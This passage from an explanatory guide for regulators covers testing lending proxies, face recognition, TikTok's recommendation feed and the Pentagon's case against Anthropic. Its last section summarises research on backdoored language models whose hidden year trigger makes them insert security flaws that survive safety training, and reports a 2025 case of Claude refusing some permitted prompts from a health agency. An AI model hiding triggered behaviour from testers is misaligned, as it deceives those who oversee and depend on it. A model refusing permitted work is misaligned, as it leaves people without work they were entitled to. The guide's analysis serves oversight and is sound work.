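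Baines and Courchane recommended that the Bureau should at least leave out of any calculation of harm borrowers whose probability of belonging to the group was below 50 per cent. In the Bureau's mortgage data, this would have excluded 4,777 Black applicants, or 40 per cent. Their argument that people should have to confirm they belong to the group before receiving compensation was stronger, because a probability can support an estimate of the total harm but is a poor basis for deciding whom to compensate.

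### Does the proxy exaggerate discrimination?

Baines and Courchane argued that errors in the proxy probably exaggerate the differences in markups. The Bureau's overcount of Black applicants seems to support them, but the number of victims and the harm to each one need to be considered separately.

If every estimated probability of being Black were 20 per cent too high, the Bureau would count 20 per cent too many Black borrowers. But it would also underestimate the extra markup each one paid, because it would spread the same extra cost over too many people. The two errors would cancel out, and the estimate of total harm would be correct.

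In practice the errors are uneven, so they do not cancel out exactly. The method overcounted Black applicants by almost half among mortgage applicants with an estimated probability between 30 and 40 per cent, but by only 4 per cent among those above 90 per cent.

The proxy could exaggerate discrimination if its mistakes coincide with high markups. For example, the method gives white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods too high a probability of being Black. If they pay more because the local dealer charges everybody more, the Bureau would attribute some of that extra cost to race. A company that makes this objection should be able to use its own data to show that markups vary with the neighbourhood among people whose surnames belong almost exclusively to white people.

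The study's other main argument is about dealers. Suppose dealer A adds 1 percentage point to everyone's interest rate and sells to 90 white and 10 Black customers. Dealer B adds 2 points and sells to 50 white and 50 Black customers. Neither dealer treats anyone differently because of race, but across both dealers, white customers pay an average markup of 1.36 points and Black customers pay 1.83, a gap of about 48 basis points.

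The arithmetic is sound, but whether it clears the lender is a legal question. If the legal test is whether a dealer treated similar customers differently, the official should compare customers of the same dealer. If the test is whether the lender's policy of letting dealers choose the markup left Black borrowers paying more, differences between dealers are part of the effect, and adjusting for the dealer would hide them. An official can publish the gap with and without that adjustment and give the legal reason for relying on one.

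Reports by a committee of the then Republican-controlled House of Representatives sided with the lenders on this. According to *The Regulatory Landscape for Indirect Auto Lenders After Ally*, a law firm's article, the reports suggested that the only acceptable test was a direct comparison of people with similar credit who borrowed similar amounts from the same dealer at about the same time.

Such a comparison at a single dealer would usually be inconclusive. Ally had funded nearly 3 million loans through 12,000 dealers, or about 250 each. Suppose a dealer had 25 Black and 200 white customers, and markups typically varied by 100 basis points between customers. The margin of error on the gap between the two groups would be about 42 basis points, too large to detect a gap of 29. But an official can calculate the gap at each dealer and average the results over thousands of dealers, which reduces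 the margin to less than one basis point. The committee's standard was therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed, at least for a lender of Ally's size.

The Bureau first responded to the study by saying it would review the findings carefully (Lyon, 2014, *CFPB to Review AFSA Challenge to Disparate Impact Methodology*). It had already published its *proxy methodology*, the computer code for the estimates, so that lenders could rerun them. Publishing the code was good practice, but the Bureau did so nine months after the Ally settlement.

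### Unintended discrimination in 2026

The Ally case depended on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. According to the consent order, nobody had told Ally that the government was alleging intentional discrimination.

In May 2018 Congress cancelled the Bureau's 2013 guidance on car loans but left in place the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, on which the guidance was based. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), the Bureau has since removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act, although courts have consistently found that the Act itself prohibits disparate impact. A federal case like Ally's is therefore very unlikely for now, but borrowers can still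 sue, and a court may have to decide between the Act's case law and the new regulation.

States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over the effects of its automated underwriting on Black and Hispanic applicants.

Lenders still have the staff to measure such effects. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the Act described a team responsible for fair lending, although the teams' tests varied widely. The interviewees said regular inspections by regulators were the main reason for this work, so lenders may do less of it if regulators inspect them less.

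An official who suspects bias should first ask for the lender's own tests. If the lender used the same kind of proxy to reassure its board, it will struggle to argue that the proxy is worthless.

### The Apple Card

An authority that tests a system properly may find that the company was right. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and published its report in March 2021.

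The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York State. It used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to compare men and women with similar credit characteristics. It also examined the bank's records and interviewed people who had complained. It found no unlawful discrimination against women but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

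The department explained that many couples assumed shared finances would lead to equal credit limits, but the bank assessed each spouse separately. Someone who had only ever been an additional user on a partner's card might have a much weaker credit record than the partner.

The investigation's main strength was its large sample. Complaints on Twitter come from people who have noticed a difference, and couples in which the wife got the higher limit had less reason to post. The choice of factors to hold constant was weaker. If women have shorter credit histories because the family's accounts are in their husbands' names, comparing men and women with similar histories will show no gap, even though women as a group get lower limits.

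Lenders may lawfully use credit history, so the department's comparison settled the legal question, but it did not show that women and men received the same credit limits. The same caution applies to adjusting for the dealer, as Ally wanted. Officials need a reason for each factor they hold constant, because adjusting for enough factors will make almost any gap disappear.

### What to fix before testing

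An official can prevent many of these arguments by writing down five things before seeing any results.

The official should first find out which settings customers use, by asking them as well as the company and getting records that prove it. If the settings vary, the official can test the default, the setting the company recommends and the one customers use most, and publish all three results. Testing Rekognition at confidence thresholds of 80, 95 and 99 percent would have cost the ACLU very little and left Amazon with much less to dispute. Each result should include missed matches as well as false ones.

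The sample should resemble what the system handles in use. For a shop, it should consist of frames from the shop's own cameras, including some taken at night, and show some people who are on the list and many who are not. For loans, the official should normally ask for every application in the period and record any that drop out of the sample. The Bureau lost about 12 per cent of its mortgage sample, almost entirely because the applicants' surnames were not on the census list.

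Before testing for bias, the official should decide how to assign people to groups and which factors to hold constant. If the official uses a proxy to assign groups, it needs to be checked on people whose group is known and who resemble the company's customers. For instance, the official could ask a random sample of borrowers to state their race voluntarily and keep the answers from the lender.

A smaller margin of error requires a larger test. An official needs about 280 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4 and 10 per cent. Congress had only about 107 members of colour, so even a careful test by the ACLU could not have measured the gap precisely. When errors are very rare, the number of comparisons can be misleading. A test of 3,000 faces against a list of 1,000 involves 3 million comparisons, but a single listed face that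 resembles many people can cause most of the false matches. The official should therefore vary the list as well as the visitors.

Finally, the official should record the system's version and the test dates, and ask the company to keep a working copy of that version. Amazon said it was constantly improving Rekognition, so nobody could later repeat the ACLU's test on the same software. Rite Aid changed suppliers, and most of the FTC's dated figures come from the last eight months of an eight-year programme, so they are good evidence only about that period.

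## Content ranking: showing what a feed does to its users

A video feed has no correct answer for an official to check, unlike face recognition, where the official can check whether two photographs show the same person. The European Commission's case against TikTok concerns what happens over hundreds of videos, each of which may be harmless, and how far the software, rather than the viewer, caused the sequence.

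### How a feed picks the next video

A large platform has too many videos to score every one for every user. One program therefore picks perhaps a few thousand candidates, such as recent videos from the user's country or ones similar to those the user watched to the end. Another program scores and ranks the candidates. In December 2021 the New York Times published a simplified version of TikTok's formula from an internal document:

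Score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is an estimated probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and V is the value TikTok puts on each kind of response. TikTok has probably changed the details since, but the structure is typical.

In this invented example, a like is worth 10 points and each second of viewing is worth 1. The user rarely likes dieting videos but tends to keep watching them.

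| | Football video | Dieting video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 6% | 2% |
| Points for likes | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected viewing time | 14 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Points for viewing time | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 14.6 | 20.2 |

The dieting video ranks first. Suppose the user taps "not interested" and the software takes 3 points off the score of every dieting video. The next one scores 17.2 and still ranks above the football video. An engineer who said the button works, because it lowered the score, and a user who said it made no difference could both be telling the truth. If TikTok ignored viewing time, the football video would score 0.6 and the dieting video 0.2, so the football video would rank first even if the user never tapped the button.

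Each view changes the estimates. If the user watches the dieting video to the end, the software predicts that she will watch similar ones for longer and picks more of them as candidates. If she swipes it away after a second, the software predicts that she will watch similar ones for less time.

Platforms also use other rules to vary the feed. TikTok uses one it calls dispersion to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that its rules allow but that may cause problems when repeated. But a limit on the share of such videos does not limit their number. If dispersion allowed one dieting video in five, someone watching 50 videos a day would see up to 10 dieting videos, and someone watching 400 would see up to 80. Officials should therefore measure both the share and the number.

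### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act in February 2024. It issued provisional findings on researchers' access to public data in October 2025. TikTok settled the advertising part of the case with binding commitments in December 2025. The Commission issued three more sets of provisional findings in 2026.

The first, on 6 February, concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that constant new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that users could easily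 dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission based these findings on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, as well as published research and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction.

An EU spokesperson said TikTok was by far the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds used most after midnight, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). But they may also use TikTok most during the day, so a better measure is the share of each platform's use that falls at night.

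The second set, in July, concerned minors. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, says it was about protections on minors' accounts, while Chan says it was about children's privacy.

The third set, on 6 November, concerned what the European Commission calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed repeatedly shows a user similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials cited as examples "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend, which can look harmless one video at a time.

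Besides obtaining TikTok's internal documents and data, the Commission examined some 20,000 videos and consulted psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design, Martin adds. It concluded that dispersion does not vary the feed enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the button is weak because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

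The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Ignoring viewing time would help the user in the example above, who lingers on dieting videos without liking them, but it would do less for someone who likes every one.

### What the Commission has to prove

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess "actual or foreseeable" harm from the design and use of their services, including serious harm to users' mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. The Commission therefore needs to show that the risk was foreseeable and that TikTok assessed it poorly or did too little about it, but it does not have to prove that TikTok made anyone ill.

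The officials who briefed journalists said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. This helps the Commission show that the risk was foreseeable, but it also lets TikTok say it did not ignore the risk.

Some of the Commission's public statements go further. Its press release says that rabbit holes "can" harm mental health. One official told journalists that a chain of hundreds or thousands of similar videos "has a negative impact on people's mental well-being". Supporting this causal claim requires research on people as well as an analysis of videos. Officials who don't need the claim should leave it out.

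Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that "every time" a user scrolls or likes a video, the algorithm serves more of the same. This is wrong if taken literally, because quickly scrolling past a video usually signals a lack of interest, and dispersion sometimes holds back similar videos. TikTok could fairly object to her statement even if the findings are right.

### TikTok's answers

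TikTok called the February findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it said the Commission had made "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate", and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

Neither statement identifies an error. TikTok may have done so in its written replies to the Commission, which are not public. Outsiders could not check the Commission's reasoning at first either. In March, a month after the first announcement, the Commission had not published the findings themselves because it still had to remove confidential material.

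TikTok gave more detail in its 2025 risk assessment report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In the report, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past behaviour may narrow what people see, and that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows its rules. It rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

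But TikTok gives one set of ratings for a group of risks that includes repeated exposure, extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, so a reader cannot tell how it rated repeated exposure alone. TikTok does not say how much repetition dispersion allows, only that it adjusts its tolerance to "the latest information". It supports the lower rating partly with figures on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove, so these figures do not show whether dispersion works.

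These gaps are serious, but the report is public, and TikTok may have better evidence that it gave only to the Commission. It would need such evidence to justify the claim that its safeguards reduce the risk to medium.

### Which claims need inside access

One Commission official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for some of the disputed claims but less so for others.

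| Disputed claim | Can outside testing settle it? | What inside access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Watching more of one kind of video brings more of it | Yes | How many real users this happens to |
| "Not interested" stops working after a while | Yes, for the behaviour tested | Whether real users have the same experience |
| Viewing time counts for more than "not interested" | Only the result, not the reason | The values in the ranking formula |
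| Dispersion reduces repetition too little | It shows how much repetition remains | How much there would be without dispersion |
| TikTok overlooked signs of compulsive use | No | Internal reports and usage data |
| Users have "direct and intuitive control" | Whether the controls work, but not whether people can find and understand them | How many users open each control, and what changes afterwards |
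| Long runs of similar videos harm mental health | No | The company's own experiments, if it measured well-being |

The Commission had TikTok's documents and data, which count as inside access even without the code, so the official's remark does not mean that it relied on outside testing alone. If the Commission read in one of those documents that viewing time outweighs "not interested", it may not need the formula. But if it inferred this from test accounts, TikTok could offer another explanation, such as that the button affects only one creator's videos or that its effect ends after a set time.

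### Separating the algorithm from the user's choices

TikTok can always answer that people see dieting videos because they choose to watch them. An official can test this by extending the earlier example, in which only one of two test accounts lingers on dieting videos.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning that it does not learn from the individual user's behaviour. An official can therefore compare the results of the same behaviour on a feed that learns from it and on one that does not.

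Suppose the official creates 25 sets of four accounts, each with the same declared age, country and type of phone. In every set, two accounts use the personalised feed and two use the other one. On each feed, one account watches every video for five seconds, and the other does the same but plays dieting videos to the end. All the accounts watch 200 videos, 20,000 in total, and experts who do not know which account saw which video label them. These are invented results for the second hundred videos:

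| Account's behaviour | Share of dieting videos, personalised feed | Share of dieting videos, feed without profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every video the same time | 4% | 3% |
| Plays dieting videos to the end | 24% | 3% |

Lingering raised the share by 20 percentage points on the personalised feed and made no difference on the feed that could not learn from it, so the increase came from the software's response to the lingering. If the increase varied across the 25 sets with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about 6 points (about 2 × 15/√25).

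The sample size here is 25 sets, not 20,000 videos, because the videos in one feed depend on those before them. The official would learn much less from 1,000 more videos from the same account than from 1,000 from new accounts. Readers can therefore infer little about the precision of the Commission's results from its figure of 20,000 videos unless they also know the number of accounts.

TikTok could accept all this and reply that it shows only that personalisation works, since somebody who watches dieting videos presumably wants more. The official therefore needs to know what happens when the user tries to stop. The 25 lingering accounts on the personalised feed watch another 200 videos for five seconds each, and half of them first tap "not interested" on ten dieting videos. In the last hundred videos, the share of dieting videos is 14 per cent for the accounts that only stopped lingering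 and 11 per cent for those that also used the button.

If the accounts in each group varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, both shares would be clearly above the normal 4 per cent, and the official could say that the feed had not returned to normal 100 videos after the user lost interest. But the 3-point gap between the groups would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the official could not say whether the button had helped. The test would need about 110 accounts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that small. An authority has to run a test large enough to detect a safeguard's effect before it calls the safeguard ineffective.

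If TikTok's logs showed that 1 per cent of its 170 million EU users behave like the lingering accounts, that would be 1.7 million people.

### What published audits found

In October 2025 Amnesty International published a test of TikTok in France. Its researchers opened three accounts as 13-year-olds and watched the sad videos that the feed offered. Within 15 to 20 minutes, videos about mental health almost filled all three feeds, and up to half of them were sad or depressive. In another experiment, with automated accounts, the share of sad or depressive videos more than doubled when the viewing history included such videos.

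The three manual accounts show that a feed can change this quickly, but not how often it does. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and the videos counted as "about mental health" can include ones that help people. The automated accounts are better evidence because they allow a comparison. But a doubling could mean a rise from 2 to 4 per cent or from 20 to 40, so the starting share matters as much as the ratio.

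In January 2025, researchers led by Hazem Ibrahim at New York University Abu Dhabi published a much larger test, which studied politics rather than mental health. Over 27 weeks before and just after the 2024 US presidential election, they ran 323 experiments with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia and collected more than 394,000 videos. They first trained each account on videos favouring one party. The Republican accounts then received about 11.8 per cent more videos matching their party than the Democratic accounts did. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the videos' likes, views and shares.

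This design compares two groups of accounts that behave alike except for their party, so it can detect a difference in what the feed shows them. It cannot identify the cause, which might be the ranking formula or the responses of millions of other users. It also describes a feed that no longer exists in the same form. New investors took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, and Tama Leaver, an internet researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, expects the American algorithm to become significantly different from the one used elsewhere.

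When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a similar test in 2022, TikTok said that the accounts' behaviour did not reflect how real people use the app. An official can meet that objection by having test accounts copy real people's behaviour. In a 2024 study of political videos on YouTube, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues programmed bots to copy the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then switched to following YouTube's recommendations, while others kept copying the users' choices. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations saw less partisan content, especially when they had started with the histories of heavy partisan viewers. In that case, what users watched depended more on their own choices than on the algorithm.

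That result covers a different platform and subject. YouTube users also often choose from a list, while TikTok plays the next video automatically. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume the answer for TikTok. To adapt the method to TikTok, an official would need real viewing histories, which EU users can request from the company and donate.

TikTok may already hold the best evidence of what a feed does to its users. Martin, citing a Bloomberg report on an internal review, describes a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after the feed showed him many videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

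His death alone cannot show what the withheld changes would have done. But if TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing them with other users would show how much the changes reduced repetition, which no outside test can measure. Companies routinely hold back a new feature from some users to find out whether it works. TikTok would still have to explain why it withheld a safety measure from so many people and what it did with the results. The Commission can require TikTok to hand over any such results for the EU.

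### Secret tests and the right to reply

Officials told journalists that they had spent two and a half years building tools to investigate platforms, and that they had to keep their testing methods secret so platforms could not game them. But TikTok has a right to challenge the evidence, which it cannot do without knowing what the tests did.

The fear that platforms will game tests is reasonable. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. A platform that learned to recognise test accounts, perhaps by their network addresses or the regular timing of their swipes, could show them a more varied feed than it shows other users.

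Under Article 79 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can base its decision only on objections that the company has been able to comment on. The company can see the Commission's file, except for confidential information and internal documents. The Commission could therefore keep a method out of the press, but the results would be hard to use if it kept the method's substance from TikTok.

The Commission could resolve most of the conflict by separating what the accounts did from how they avoided detection:

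| Give to TikTok | Keep secret |
|---|---|
| What each account did, including how long it watched and what it tapped | Network addresses, devices and automation software |
| Dates, countries and declared ages | Dates and subjects of future tests |
| Every video shown, in order, with the experts' labels and instructions | Accounts still in use |
| All results, including tests that found nothing | How the Commission checks whether a platform has spotted its accounts |

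TikTok could then repeat the test with its own accounts to see whether it gets similar results. If the Commission changes its accounts and subjects each time, TikTok would learn little that helps it recognise the next test. It would still learn which subjects the Commission cared about, and might improve the feed only for those. The Commission could guard against this by testing other subjects as well.

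TikTok may also want the names of the test accounts so it can check in its logs whether they behaved as the Commission says. The Commission can disclose the names once it has retired the accounts. If the logs would still reveal how the accounts avoided detection, the Commission could instead give the names to an independent expert, who would compare the logs with the script and report any differences to both sides.

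The Commission is in an awkward position because it keeps its own tests secret while objecting to a dispersion system whose tolerance TikTok does not publish. Both have a plausible reason for secrecy, since creators might exploit a published tolerance and platforms might exploit a published test. But neither reason justifies withholding the information from the other side in the proceedings.

### What platforms tell American courts about ranking

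Platforms also describe their ranking systems in court, sometimes in different terms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade associations for the platforms challenged Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or rank posts. They argued that selecting and ordering posts is expression protected by the First Amendment. The US Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but a majority accepted this argument for feeds such as Facebook's and YouTube's. In a footnote, the majority left open whether the argument also holds for feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards of the platform's own.

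TikTok made a similar argument in 2024, when it challenged the US law requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business. It said its choice of videos was editorial expression.

In liability cases, platforms rely on section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post, so it helps them to describe ranking as a way of delivering other people's posts. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about terrorist content, the Supreme Court accepted a similar description, saying that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", matching any post with any user likely to view it.

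Survivors and relatives of victims of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies in the case now known as *Patterson v. Meta*. They alleged that addictive platforms had fed the gunman extremist content and helped to radicalise him. In their *Brief for Defendants-Respondents* (2026), Meta, Google and Reddit argued that section 230 protects algorithms as tools for publishing other people's content, and that the First Amendment also protects them as a form of editorial choice. The companies used the phrase "neutral means" to defend features such as stickers and editing tools, but did not call the ranking neutral. CCIA (2026), a trade association that was also a party in the *Moody* litigation, told the court that choices about which signals to weigh are as "expressive" as the websites themselves.

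In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), three of the five judges in the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, accepted both arguments and dismissed the claims. They acknowledged that this gave the companies a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position. Section 230 protects the companies if the recommendations are other people's speech, and the First Amendment protects them if the recommendations are their own.

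A federal appeals court had reached the opposite result in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a child died imitating a video the app had recommended. The court reasoned that section 230 does not cover recommendations if they are the platform's own expression. TikTok had not raised the First Amendment.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo claims by four votes to three on 23 November 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). It held that the gunman's crime was too extraordinary a consequence of the platforms' design for the companies to be liable. It did not decide whether section 230 or the First Amendment protects ranking by Meta, Google and Reddit. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the majority limited this holding to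 cases where the platform allegedly harmed the attacker rather than the people suing. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote was decisive, had "little doubt" that somebody could allege a sufficient link between a platform's design and young users' mental health.

The decision leaves room for cases about harm to users themselves, which is closer to what the Commission alleges. The dissenters in the lower court also distinguished features that work whatever the content, such as autoplay and night-time notifications, from the choice of videos. The Commission's February findings are mostly about those features, and its November findings are about the choice of videos. An American court would probably accept claims like the February ones more readily.

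The two accounts of ranking can both be true. Other people made the videos and the platform arranged them, just as a newspaper editor chooses which readers' letters to print but does not write them. The law can protect the editor in both roles without contradiction, as the three judges held. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, takes the middle position that section 230 should protect recommendations unless the platform contributes to what makes the content unlawful by more than amplifying it.

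Companies and regulators disagree about how much of a feed reflects the platform's judgement. The user's behaviour determines the estimates in the ranking formula, and the company chooses the values. TikTok also chooses which themes dispersion covers. So a company cannot consistently tell a court that its feed expresses its own judgement and tell a regulator that users alone determine what they see. TikTok has come close to saying both. In its risk report, it attributes harm to adults to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", although it also accepts that its recommendations may narrow what people see.

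An official can ask the company to reconcile the two accounts by listing which parts of the ranking it sets and which depend on the user. But what a company says in a court filing may not be an admission about how its feed works. Meta, Google and Reddit argued that the footnote in *Moody* did not apply to them partly because the Buffalo complaints said the feeds had shown the gunman things he had not looked for. The companies could use that allegation without accepting it, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the alleged facts are true.

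## Language models: what the weights contain and who can change them

TikTok can change its feed for every user overnight because the ranking software runs on its own servers, but a developer that has delivered a language model to a customer may be unable to change it. In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing in part that the company could alter its model, Claude. Two federal courts reviewed the designation under different statutes and reached opposite results.

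### What a developer can change after delivery

A developer's control over a model depends largely on where the weights are. If a customer uses a chatbot on the developer's servers, the developer controls the whole service. If the customer or its cloud provider runs a separate copy of the weights, the developer can reach that copy only if someone gives the developer a connection.

| What the developer might do | Model on the developer's servers | Copy on a customer's closed system |
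|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | Yes | No |
| Change filters or standing instructions | Yes, at any time | Only if the customer installs the change |
| Read the prompts | Usually, within the contract | No |
| Change the weights | Yes, by replacing the model | Only by supplying a new version, which the customer has to install |
| Forbid a use by contract | Yes | Yes, but it may never learn of a breach |

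Ordinary use does not change a language model's weights. Anyone who stores the weights file can confirm this with a checksum, which is a short code computed from the file. If any number in the file changes, so does the code.

The developer determines how the next version of the model will behave through training, and can make it refuse a task either deliberately or by accident. The customer cannot read the new weights like a list of rules, so they must test the model to learn how it behaves.

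Tests work well for detecting refusals on a known subject. An army that fears a new version won't help to steer drones can ask it to do so a thousand times. Tests are much worse at finding behaviour with an unknown trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, demonstrated this by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the flaws. Random prompts often miss rare triggers too. If one prompt in 10,000 sets off the behaviour, a test of 3,000 prompts has about a 26 per cent chance of finding it.

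### The Department's claim and Anthropic's answer

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department had its own version, Claude Gov. When the Department demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused the day before, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation under two statutes.

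Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the technical case in a four-page memo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced", and that the Department would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

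Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, testified that the company's role ended when it provided the model to the Department or its main contractor. After that, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users typed into it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

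This refutes the claim about interference during operations. It also refutes the claim about degrading, since the weights of a deployed model stay the same until somebody replaces them. But it does not refute the claim about hidden biases, because Anthropic trains the model. Ramasamy replied that cloud providers and the Department test every version before using it. That testing is reassuring about ordinary faults, but less so about a trigger that nobody thinks to test.

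### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin decided the case under the older statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The Department's record described no technical means by which the company could interfere, and the government had "backed away" from the claim.

By the July hearing, the Department of War's lawyers had shifted their argument to new versions of the model. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a set of notes on the hearing, records their argument that the Department can take a rifle apart to check it but not a model, so every update is a chance to slip in a new guardrail. They pointed to an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic's lawyer called the change of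 argument evidence that the Department's original reason was a pretext.

The judge gave the incident little weight because the health agency had been using the commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that many suppliers of defence software could hide an unwanted function in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so trust was the only factor specific to Anthropic.

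Section 3252 covers adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. The government's behaviour also counted against it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, saying "we are very close here", and agencies later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Lin held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company should have had a hearing first, and that the Department had not explained why milder measures would not work.

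Her comparison with other software suppliers is good evidence that the Department singled out Anthropic. It answers the technical point less well, because reviewers can read ordinary source code but can't read weights in the same way. But the Department did not argue that point in its record, which did not discuss the Department's own testing or why testing would miss a hidden bias. Anthropic's published research on hidden triggers would have been better evidence than the incident at the health agency.

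### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction over cases under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court refused in April to suspend the designation, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026.

The 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, among other things. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Read this way, neither word requires a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over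 Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's summary that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

On that reading, the missing kill switch hardly mattered, because Anthropic shapes Claude whenever it trains a new version and the Department could not make do with old versions that the majority described as "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had already said at the May hearing that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority concluded that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the Department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

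The majority also accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic had since replied and lost. It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Department was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its statements about regulating AI.

The majority was right about new versions, but it had less evidence that they posed a risk. Anthropic had put its two prohibitions in a contract, and the government's example of a guardrail blocking permitted work involved the commercial model. The majority relied on a prediction that a company with strong views about certain uses might one day train those views into its product. A customer could reasonably worry about this, and the same worry would apply to any developer that believed in its own usage policy.

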